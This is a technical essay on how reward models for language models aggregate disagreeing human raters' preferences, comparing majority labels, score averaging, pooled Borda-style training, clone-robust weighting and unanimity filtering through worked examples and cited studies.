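Impartial culture is unrealistic because raters do not choose at random between a clear answer and gibberish. Liu, Long and colleagues therefore prove a similar bound for the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A rater draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then draws each later choice in the same way from the remaining responses. The bound requires the weights to stay between two fixed limits as the number of responses grows, and its constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

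In the Luce model, a random rater prefers y to y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the reward. A reward function therefore describes the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from the population's. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, adding enough raters would make the cycles disappear. This result therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reward models are fundamentally incapable of fully capturing human preferences.

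A cycle among three raters may thus result from too few votes, as a wrong majority does in the jury theorem. But if the population itself is divided like the three raters above, the cycle will persist as more raters are added. Developers can distinguish these two causes by collecting more judgements on the three pairs involved.

Whether majority votes can form a cycle also depends on what the raters disagree about. Suppose they disagree only about length, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities among an odd number of such voters cannot form a cycle. Length was the most common cause of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues categorised, but raters who weigh length against format and caution can still produce cycles.

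A cycle also does less harm if it involves only lower-ranked responses. Liu, Long and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, so the best response is still clear. Under their assumptions, though, such a response becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the probability that one exists falls like 1/√n with three raters and like 1/n^(2/3) with five.

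There is little evidence about cycles in real data. Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that cycles occur outside theory, but they do not estimate how often they occur among raters of language model responses. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, but its "voters" were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and its "candidates" were language models. A subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle. Accuracy and speed also conflict more directly than two people's tastes usually do, so 51 out of 57 is a poor guide to how often cycles occur among human raters.

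*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs test sets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples. It takes responses with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, then changes the criterion from one pair to the next so that the preferences form a cycle. A single rater whose standard shifts between comparisons could produce a cycle in the same way, but because these examples were constructed, they don't show how often raters do so.

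Some developers remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a process that looks for labels contradicting a reference reward model aligned with human judgements, then corrects them or gives them less weight. This is sensible if the cycle comes from careless labelling, but if it comes from three groups of raters, each with a consistent ranking, the correction has to overrule one of the majorities, and the reference model determines which.

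### How reward models score contested pairs

Contested pairs are common, even if cycles are rare, and Zhang and colleagues tested how reward models treat them. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one model on majority labels and another on pooled labels ("all labels" in the table below). They tested the models on 500 held-out examples from each dataset.

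For each pair, they recorded the probability the model gave to whichever response it scored higher. This probability is never below 50 per cent and measures how decisive the model is, whether or not raters agree with its choice. The table gives the averages for pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice ("agreed") and pairs that most raters called a tie ("tied").

| Training data | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs |
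|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 67% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 75% | 67% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 72% | 63% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the models favoured one response about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed pairs, even when trained on all the labels. An ideal model would have shown a much smaller preference on contested pairs, or none.

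They also trained a different kind of reward model on HelpSteer2, which predicts each response's score from 1 to 5. When they trained it on aggregated labels, the average gap between the two predicted scores was 1.57 on agreed pairs, 0.86 on tied pairs and 1.22 on contested pairs. The gap on contested pairs was about halfway between the other two, but it rose to 1.34 on the pairs that divided raters most strongly, where each response had a rater who significantly preferred it.

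A second test asked whether a small reward gap could serve as a warning of strong disagreement. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen strongly contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair that is not strongly contested. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2 with majority labels, and 0.438 and 0.489 with all labels. If the test sets had the same mix as the full datasets, each contained only about 55 to 75 strongly contested pairs, so chance could move these scores by about 0.04. The scores are consistent with guessing, and none suggests that a small gap is a useful warning.

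Larger models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a published Bradley-Terry reward model, scored 0.494. It gave its preferred response an average probability of 84 per cent on agreed pairs and 76 per cent on ties. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, trained on aggregated labels, scored 0.400, which means that strongly contested pairs tended to have larger gaps than the others.

Keeping all the labels therefore made the models less confident in general without helping them detect disagreement between raters. On MultiPref, average confidence fell by 12 percentage points on agreed pairs and 8 points on ties. Accuracy in predicting individual raters' choices was similar with majority labels (66.3 per cent) and all labels (64.8 per cent).

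This is consistent with the Bradley-Terry arithmetic, in which a 3–2 split gives a predicted preference of exactly 60 per cent, because that calculation applies to a pair in the training data, fitted alone. For a new pair, the model has to recognise from the text that raters will disagree, and its single reward difference has to express both which response is better and how widely people agree. If most raters like detail, a much longer answer may get a much higher reward even though a large minority dislikes it. A larger training set might help, since each of these datasets has only about 10,000 pairs. The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested would push a language model in further training about as strongly towards one side of a dispute as towards an answer everyone prefers.

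## Forcing a ranking by averaging scores or pooling labels

Majority labels rank A, the bare figure, first no matter how strongly raters 4 and 5 object to it. Developers who want the strength of an objection to count can ask raters for scores and average them. If they have only comparisons, they can at least keep every rater's choice in the training data, which distinguishes a 3–2 split from a unanimous vote.

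### Averaging scores

Suppose the five raters score A and B, the answer with caveats, from 1 to 5.

| Response | Raters 1, 2 and 3 | Raters 4 and 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |

B wins because raters 4 and 5 each score it 4 points above A, which outweighs the other three raters each scoring it 1 point below. If raters 4 and 5 instead avoid the ends of the scale and give A 3 and B 4, the means become 3.6 for A and 3.4 for B. A then wins, although all five raters rank the two responses as before.

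A reward model learns these average scores if training minimises the squared differences between its rewards and the raters' scores. For one response, the loss is Σ(r − sᵢ)², where r is the reward and sᵢ is the score from rater i. Its derivative with respect to r, 2Σ(r − sᵢ), is zero when r is the average score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this holds whatever makes the scores differ, as long as the model can give each response any reward.

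Averaging treats a point from rater 1 as equal to a point from rater 4. In the first set of scores, raters 4 and 5 may think A is dangerous, or they may just give ones and fives freely, and the scores would look the same either way. How far different people's scores can be compared is an old problem in welfare economics, and the section on collective choice theory discusses Sen's treatment of it.

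One defence of averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) rely on it in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. If a group's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. But the theorem doesn't supply the weights. Switching from the first set of scores to the second affects the comparison in the same way as cutting the weight of raters 4 and 5 to a quarter, which is enough to change the winner.

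*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a different argument for weighted sums. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding 10 to all of one person's rewards changes none of her choices, so it should not change the group's ranking either. A weighted sum meets this requirement because every response's total rises by the same amount. Ranking responses by the reward of whoever likes them least does not, because the addition can change who that is. The paper recommends equal weights, arguing that any others would need a strong justification. In this model, however, the size of the differences between a person's rewards depends on how consistently she chooses, so equal weights treat a careless rater as if her preferences were weak.

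### Standardising each rater's scores

An obvious fix is to subtract each rater's average from her scores and divide by her standard deviation. Suppose the raters score all four responses, and consider two versions of the scores from raters 4 and 5.

| Raters | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 and 5, wide range | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 and 5, narrow range | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 |

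The narrow scores are the wide ones squeezed into a quarter of the range. Standardising makes them identical, so B beats A by 0.74 to 0.20 in both cases. Standardising is the right correction if raters 4 and 5 hold the same opinions in both versions and only use the scale differently. It also removes differences between strict and lenient raters.

If the narrow scores instead reflect a milder opinion, standardising exaggerates it, because every rater's scores end up with the same spread. The result also depends on which responses each rater scored. If the five had scored only A and B, each would have one response at +1 and the other at −1, and A would win by 0.2 to −0.2, as in a majority vote. Scoring C and D doesn't change the raw means of A and B. If a rater sees only poor responses, standardising lifts the best of them to the level of other raters' good ones. Developers can limit this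 by giving all raters some responses in common.

### Pooled labels and the Borda score

Pooled labels keep all the raters' choices, so for one prompt the loss is

L(r) = −Σ P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

This is the loss for majority labels, with the 1 or 0 replaced by P(y ≻ y′), the share of raters who prefer y to y′.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this loss ranks responses by Borda score, which is how often raters prefer a response to another response chosen at random. The proof assumes that each response can receive any reward and that every pair of responses is equally common in the data.

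1. Take one pair and write d for r(y) − r(y′) and P for the share who prefer y. The pair contributes −P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log σ(−d) to the loss.
2. The derivative of log σ(d) is 1 − σ(d). The derivative of the pair's contribution with respect to r(y) is therefore σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the actual share.
3. At the minimum, these derivatives add up to zero over all the rivals of y. This gives Σ P(y ≻ y′) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)).
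4. The left-hand side is the Borda score of y times the number of rivals. The rest of the proof is the same as for majority labels, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 3 to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments. The equation requires the model to match each response's total share of wins, but not the result of each pair.

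In the painkiller example, each response gets one point whenever a rater prefers it to a rival.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 5 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |

Fitting the model to these votes gives rewards of about 1.17 for B, 0.39 for A, −0.09 for C and −1.48 for D. The model therefore predicts that 69 per cent of raters prefer B to A, although 60 per cent prefer A to B. If the language model was equally likely to write A or B beforehand, further training with β = 10 makes it write B about 2,400 times as often as A.

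### How the other responses change the ranking

If developers leave out C and D, A beats B by three points to two, even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B. Majority labels put A first with or without C and D.

The ranking also depends on how often each response appears. Suppose developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Against C or D, B wins 100 per cent of the votes and A wins 60 per cent, so B does 40 points better. Against A or B, A does 10 points better than B, counting a comparison of a response with itself as a tie. If s is the share of drawn responses that are C or D, B ranks above A when s is more than one fifth, because 0.4s is then greater than 0.1(1 − s).

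When two responses are close, much smaller changes in how often each response is drawn can reverse their ranking. Shirali and colleagues describe two equally large groups of users who choose by the Bradley-Terry model. The first group values responses y₁, y₂ and y₃ at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. Across both groups, y₂ beats y₁ 50.2 per cent of the time, but y₁ does better against y₃ than y₂ does. If y₁ and y₂ are equally common, raising the share of y₃ from 2 to 4 per cent of the drawn responses moves y₁ above y₂. Collecting more data does not help, because the reversal comes from the proportions of the responses and not from sampling error.

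To see whether this happens outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then tested whether the Borda ranking of the options would change if the options appeared in other proportions. The ranking changed for 306 questions, or one in five, and the top option changed for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the probability away from equal proportions was enough to change the ranking. The one-in-five figure may not apply to reward modelling, because survey options such as "very likely" and "not at all likely" are not much like rival answers from a chatbot.

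Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can exploit this dependence. Suppose raters 1 and 2 falsely rank B last, reporting the order A, D, C, B. B then falls from 12 points to 8, while A keeps its 9 and wins. The two raters would need to know roughly how the others vote and be shown the right pairs, which is hard for an ordinary paid rater but easier for an organised group.

### Near-duplicate responses

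Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words, so how often each answer appears in a dataset can be an accident of sampling. Suppose developers add seven paraphrases of A to the four responses, and the raters find each paraphrase exactly as good as the original. If a tie counts as half a vote, A gains 2.5 points from every paraphrase and B gains 2. A now has 26.5 points and B has 26, so A ranks first. Adding seven paraphrases of B instead would also put A first, by 30 points to 29.5, because they also reduce the share of comparisons against C and D.

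Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard reward learning has this weakness and propose a weighted loss:

L(r) = −Σ w(y) · w(y′) · P(y ≻ y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The last term is a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite. The weight w(y) is the probability that y is the response in the dataset nearest to a random point in the space of all possible responses. If A, B, C and D each start with a quarter of the weight, adding paraphrases of A only divides A's quarter among A and its paraphrases. C and D still have half of the total weight between them, and B stays first.

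The guarantee assumes that responses close together in this space get similar votes. That is plausible when only an adjective changes, but less so for a tenfold error in a dose, which can also be a very small change to the text. Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on answers to one prompt, with language models as raters. Adding near-duplicates moved the rewards significantly more under the standard loss than under the weighted one. This result agrees with the proof, but a test on one prompt without human raters is weak evidence for how well the method works in practice.

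The weights correct only for copies. C and D are separate responses, and B leads because of them. If developers had sampled neither, A would still rank first, with or without weights.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion she had in mind that day. Their Borda theorem applies to all such causes, so it covers a single rater who uses different standards on different days as well as raters whose standards differ from each other's.

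They also show how pooling treats strong feelings. Let z be the hidden context, for example the rater, and let u(y, z) be the value of response y in that context. Then

Borda(y) = E[F_z(u(y, z))]

where F_z gives the share of responses that are worth less in context z, counting ties as half. Each rater's value is thus replaced with a percentile before averaging. It makes no difference whether raters 4 and 5 would have used a wide or a narrow range of scores, but it also makes no difference whether they find A dangerous or slightly annoying.

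Their opening example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students, but a minority badly need the information. Pooling counts how many users prefer other content, so it gives information about the grant a low reward, even though including it would do more good on average.

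Pooling ranks responses by their average value if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This condition fails when one response divides people more than the others, as A does. In the following counter-example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the 10 per cent who dislike y₂ are among the 40 per cent who dislike y₁.

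| Response | Value | Average value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| y₂ | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| y₃ | 2 to everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

Here y₁ has the highest average value, and 60 per cent of people prefer it to either alternative, so averaged values and majority labels would both put it first. Pooled labels put y₂ first, because 90 per cent of people prefer it to y₃.

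Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without specifying which criterion applied to each pair. At first, the models could infer the criterion from the prompt, since harmful requests appeared mostly in the harmlessness data. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion.

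They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. One response in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The jailbreak rate below is how often a model gave the harmful response the higher reward. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its rewards matched human raters' choice of the more helpful of two answers to an ordinary request.

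| Reward model | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one reward per response | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution of rewards, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution of rewards, ranked by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of labels gave a model that preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time. This fits the Borda theorem but is only a weak test of it, because any rule that mixes the two criteria would probably give a result between those in the first two rows. The team tested the theorem more directly on artificial data, where the learned rewards closely followed the Borda scores and differed from the average values.

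The last two rows come from a model that gives each response a spread of possible rewards. A harmful but informative answer gets a wide spread because it does well on one criterion and badly on the other. Ranking responses by the bottom 1 per cent of their spread roughly halved the jailbreak rate compared with ordinary pooling, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. Relabelling created most of the disagreement in this test, which makes it more regular than disagreement between people. The test doesn't show that the method would detect contested pairs in a dataset such as MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models could not detect them.

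### Why comparisons do not reveal the average

In general, no method of fitting the same labels can recover the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values response y at 0. In the first, half the people value y′ at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. If people always choose the response they value more, half of each population chooses y′ and half chooses y, so any method must give the same answer for both populations.

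When raters choose with some randomness, they choose more consistently the more they care, but their choices barely distinguish strong preferences from even stronger ones because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends. A person whose reward for one response is higher by 10 chooses it 99.995 per cent of the time, so a lead of 20 looks almost the same. Suppose 60 per cent of people favour y by 3 and the rest favour y′ by 20. Together they choose y about 57 per cent of the time, as they would if everyone favoured it by 0.29, even though y′ is better by 6.2 on average. Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two Bradley-Terry raters and unlimited data, no method can guarantee that its error in estimating their average rewards stays below any fixed limit.

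These results assume that developers don't know which labels came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, under certain assumptions about how people's rewards depend on the features of a response. Developers who keep an anonymous rater identifier with each label could try this.

### How much average welfare pooling can lose

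Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can get. They assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability σ(η · (u(y) − u(y′))). The number η measures how sharply people choose. With η = 10, someone for whom y is worth 0.1 more picks it 73 per cent of the time. The distortion of a training method is

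distortion = max over all populations of [best achievable average value / average value of the trained model]

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy. If each person makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 5 when η = 10. The table compares methods for large η. The last column covers training that limits how far the language model may move from its starting point, and judges the result against the best policy within the same limit.

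| Method | No limit on movement | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
| Pooled labels and a reward model | Between about η and a multiple of η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About η/2 | About η/2 |

Nash learning skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose responses win most often against those of its strongest rival. It has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. Pooled training's is at least about twice as high, and far higher once the limit applies. If developers also choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, pooled training's distortion has no upper bound for a given η.

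The losses grow as people choose more sharply, because a sharp choice reveals the order of two responses but not the distance between them. Suppose η = 10, and 30 per cent of people value y at 1 and y′ at 0, while 70 per cent value y at 0 and y′ at 0.1. The first group almost always picks y, and the second picks y′ 73 per cent of the time, so y′ wins overall by 51 per cent to 49. The average value of y′ is 0.07 and that of y is 0.3, so choosing y′ loses more than three quarters of the achievable value. Majority labels and Nash learning would also lead to y′, since there are only two responses and most votes go to y′.

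These bounds are for the worst possible population. In a milder test, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained a reward model on their pooled labels. It agreed with the average reward on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. A method that had a label from every type and trained only where all three agreed reached 93.9 per cent. Comparing rewards on the 0-to-1 scale also requires 0.1 to mean the same for everyone, which was in doubt with the raters' scores. If the 70 per cent had understated the strength of their preference, y′ might have been the better choice.

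### Broad acceptance or blandness

Pooling improves on majority labels by keeping the vote shares, so raters 4 and 5 influence the result even though they are outvoted in every comparison involving A. It also respects unanimity when each response can receive any reward. If every rater prefers y to y′, then any rater who prefers y′ to some third response must also prefer y to it. So y does at least as well as y′ against every other response, wins the direct comparison, and has the higher Borda score. B, C and D therefore keep the order all five raters gave them. As with majority labels, the guarantee can fail for reward models that compute rewards from a response's features.

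Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score favours broad acceptance over deep support. It tends to pick a response that no group strongly objects to, such as B. They also cite the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the criticism with summaries of three lengths, judged by three equally large groups.

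| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda score. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, it beats each of the others by only 50.3 per cent to 49.7. That gives it a reward lead of 0.013, so training with β = 10 would make the model write it 14 per cent more often than either rival. If people always picked the summary they valued more, the medium one would win two thirds of the votes, its lead would be 0.69, and the same training would favour it by about 1,000 to 1. Blandness is therefore a serious problem mainly when people consistently choose the summary they prefer and developers optimise the model strongly for the reward.

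Wojtowicz and colleagues also criticize pooled training for down-weighting minority groups. The Pell Grant example supports this criticism when pooling is measured against average value. Compared with majority labels, however, pooling can give a minority more influence, as it does for raters 4 and 5. Their votes put B first, but whether it deserves that place depends on how much they mind the bare figure. The better answer on average is B under their first set of scores and A under their second, but the pooled data contain the same comparisons in both cases.

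## Ranking only where all raters agree

Comparisons cannot show whether A or B is better on average, so developers can leave that pair unranked. They still rank B above C, because no rater disagrees.

### Building the ordering

The procedure has four steps.

1. Every rater judges every pair of responses to a prompt.
2. Developers keep a pair if all raters prefer the same response, and leave it unranked if anyone dissents.
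3. They close the result under transitivity, adding every ranking that follows from those they already have.
4. They cross out every response that ranks below another. Those that remain are the maximal responses.

In the painkiller example, step 2 ranks B above C and C above D, and leaves A unranked. Step 3 adds nothing to this ordering, and step 4 crosses out C and D.

Unlike the pooled ranking, this ordering compares two responses using only the votes on that pair. A and B therefore stay unranked if developers remove C and D or add paraphrases of A.

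Step 3 adds nothing when every rater has a transitive ranking and has judged every pair. Its practical use is to reduce the number of questions raters have to answer. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works out what follows by transitivity after each answer and skips any pair already decided. Once rater 1 has put A above B, B above C and C above D, she doesn't need to judge the other three pairs. The method also prevents cyclic answers, which Rodemann and colleagues regard as lapses of attention, since people who give them usually accept transitivity as a principle. But it skips the questions that could have exposed a mistake.

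Closing the result under transitivity can rank a response above itself if different raters judge different pairs. For example, suppose that among the three raters whose majorities formed a cycle, raters 1 and 3 compare X with Y, raters 1 and 2 compare Y with Z, and raters 2 and 3 compare Z with X. Each panel is unanimous, so step 3 puts X above itself. This can also happen if developers count "cannot compare" as agreement. Ties are less of a problem if they mean that the rater finds two responses equally good. Developers can then rank y above y′ when at least one rater prefers y and none prefers y′, and the ordering stays transitive.

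The ordering ignores how strongly raters prefer one option to another. A and B are unranked whether raters 4 and 5 score B four points above A or only one. Rodemann and colleagues object that keeping only what all the rankings share wastes a lot of information when the rankings come from underlying scores. They suggest recording signs of preference strength while collecting the judgements, and using these to rank more pairs.

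### How quickly the ordering thins

Suppose each of n raters independently takes the more common view of a pair with probability p. The probability that they all agree is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.8, two raters agree on 68 per cent of pairs, which is realistic. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the usual consistency of human preference labels at 60 to 75 per cent, and Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report 72 per cent for a large set of comparisons between summaries. The middle column below shows how the share of unanimous pairs falls as developers add raters.

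| Raters | Every pair has p = 0.8 | One third undisputed, the rest split 60–40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 68% |
| 3 | 52% | 52% |
| 5 | 33% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 34% |

The last column describes a dataset in which everyone agrees on a third of the pairs and the population splits 60–40 on the others. With two or three raters per pair, it cannot be distinguished from the first dataset, but with ten, three times as many of its pairs are still ranked. Adding raters reduces the share of pairs that are ranked towards the share that nobody disputes, and developers need more than three raters per pair to find out how large that share is.

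Developers lose far more data if they require raters to give identical scores than if they require them only to agree on the order. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on five-point scales. Each response had about three raters, and their ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases. But raters can give different scores and still agree on the order, as when one gives two responses 5 and 3 and another gives them 4 and 2. Developers should therefore check for unanimity on the order.

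### Telling a slip from an objection

Requiring all raters to agree discards some pairs on which they hold the same view, because raters make mistakes. If five raters share a view but each independently gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, all five give the right answer in only 59 per cent of cases (0.9⁵), and the rule discards the other 41 per cent.

Developers can recover many of these pairs by estimating how often each rater errs. Gupta and Narayanan (2018), in *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, assume that every pair has a true order, which rater k reports backwards with probability r_k. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each order is to be the true one:

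P(y is better | votes) ∝ P(y is better | features) · Π P(vote of rater k | y is better)

The last factor is 1 − r_k if rater k chose y and r_k if she chose y′. The algorithm then re-estimates each r_k from how often that rater disagrees with the likely order, refits the relationship between the responses' features and their order, and repeats until the estimates converge.

If each rater's error rate is 10 per cent and the features favour neither response, a 4–1 vote gives odds of 729 to 1 that the four are right. Accepting 4–1 votes as well as unanimous ones would keep 92 per cent of the undisputed pairs instead of 59 per cent.

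The algorithm's weakness is its assumption that every pair has a true order. When it is applied to the painkiller rankings without any features, the best-fitting solution gives raters 1, 2 and 3 an error rate of zero and raters 4 and 5 an error rate of one half, because those two contradict the others on three of the six pairs. A vote with an error rate of one half carries no information, so the algorithm ranks A first and treats two consistent raters as if they were choosing at random. Gupta and Narayanan also have a version in which error rates vary with the pair. It could learn that raters 4 and 5 disagree with the others only over bare figures, but it would still count this disagreement as error.

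A model meant to recover undisputed pairs must therefore allow for contested ones, and the votes alone often don't distinguish the two. An undisputed pair on which raters slip 10 per cent of the time produces a 4–1 vote 33 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for a pair on which the population holds firm views split 60–40. Repeating the question distinguishes them much better, and developers need to ask only the lone dissenter again, which adds one judgement per 4–1 pair.

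Raters can also resolve some disagreements through discussion. Gooding and Mansoor report that agreement among the researchers who compared summaries rose to about 95 per cent when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion reveals oversights, but it may also lead a rater who had a good reason to dissent to give in.

### Accepting a supermajority

A cheaper remedy is to rank a pair whenever a large enough share of raters agree, say four out of five. This makes no difference to the painkiller example, where every contested pair splits 3–2. In general, it lets developers keep more undisputed pairs, but also more contested ones. With the error rates above, requiring four out of five raises the share of undisputed pairs kept from 59 to 92 per cent, and the share of 60–40 pairs kept from 9 to 42 per cent.

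Relaxing the rule can also bring back cycles. A cycle among three responses needs enough votes for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. A rater with a transitive ranking can support at most two of these comparisons, so n raters cast at most 2n votes across the three. The comparisons cannot all receive votes from more than two thirds of the raters, so any threshold above two thirds rules out such a cycle. A threshold of exactly two thirds does not, because two of the three raters supported each comparison in the earlier example's cycle.

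The same count works for m responses. A rater can support at most m − 1 of the m comparisons in a cycle, so a threshold above (m − 1)/m makes a cycle impossible. A lower threshold is enough to rule out shorter cycles. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *On the reversal bias of the Minimax social choice correspondence*, attribute the exact result to a 1979 paper by Greenberg: a threshold guarantees an unbeaten response, whatever the raters' rankings, if and only if it exceeds (m − 1)/m of the raters.

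With five raters, this means four votes are needed when there are three or four responses, and all five when there are five or more. In general, n raters can safely overrule one dissenter only if there are fewer than n responses. A language model can write any number of responses to a prompt, and as the number of responses m grows, (m − 1)/m approaches 1, so no threshold below unanimity is safe for every m.

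Even when cycles are impossible, the result may not be transitive. Suppose five raters rank four responses as follows, and developers require four votes.

| Raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | W | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 4 | Y | Z | W | X |
| 5 | Z | W | X | Y |

Four of the five raters prefer W to X, four prefer X to Y, and four prefer Y to Z. Only three prefer W to Y, so that pair stays unranked and the ranking is not transitive. Taking the transitive closure would place W above Y, and also above Z, even though three raters prefer Z to W. Closure is harmless when a pair is ranked only if all raters agree.

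### One rater's veto

Unanimity avoids cycles because every ranked pair matches every rater's own ranking, and nobody's ranking contains a cycle. A rule could get the same protection by giving a veto to only one rater. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) sets out a theorem by Nakamura about voting rules in general. Each rule has a limit on the number of options, below which some option always remains unbeaten. A rule has no finite limit only if at least one rater belongs to every group that can decide a pair, and so has a veto. If the rule also treats all raters alike, they all have a veto, and it is the unanimity rule.

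The veto works as intended for raters 4 and 5, since it stops three people who like plain answers from outvoting a concern about safety. But a careless rater has the same power. If a sixth rater joins the panel and ranks the four responses at random, there is only a one in six chance that the full order of B above C above D remains. Suppose that in a larger dataset one rater in twenty answers at random and the others never make mistakes. Panels of five would lose 12 per cent of the otherwise undisputed pairs, and panels of ten would lose 22 per cent.

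A rater can also deliberately use the veto to leave any pair unranked. Unlike someone trying to manipulate pooled labels, she doesn't need to know how the others will vote. But her false answer can't get the opposite ranking accepted, so how much she gains depends on what developers do with unranked pairs.

Excluding a few bad raters will probably not solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of these pairs in PRISM and on about a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, so these figures overstate carelessness, but they still suggest that ordinary raters give unstable answers too.

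### How developers filter for agreement

In practice, developers often remove dissenting ratings before they remove pairs, which makes it harder for a single rater to exclude a pair. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three raters scored each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. As in HelpSteer3, the team kept only the three closest scores and dropped samples in which these still differed by more than 2 points, about 10 per cent in this case. The vendor also removed the work of raters it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. In total, the published dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

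Cohen's kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first data to 0.791 in the final version. Clearer instructions probably account for some of the increase, but discarding the scores that disagree would raise kappa even if no rater's judgement had improved. This process would treat raters 4 and 5's scores for A as outliers and discard them. If these raters objected to bare figures on many prompts, the vendor might remove them from the pool. The painkiller data would then look unanimous, with A ranked first.

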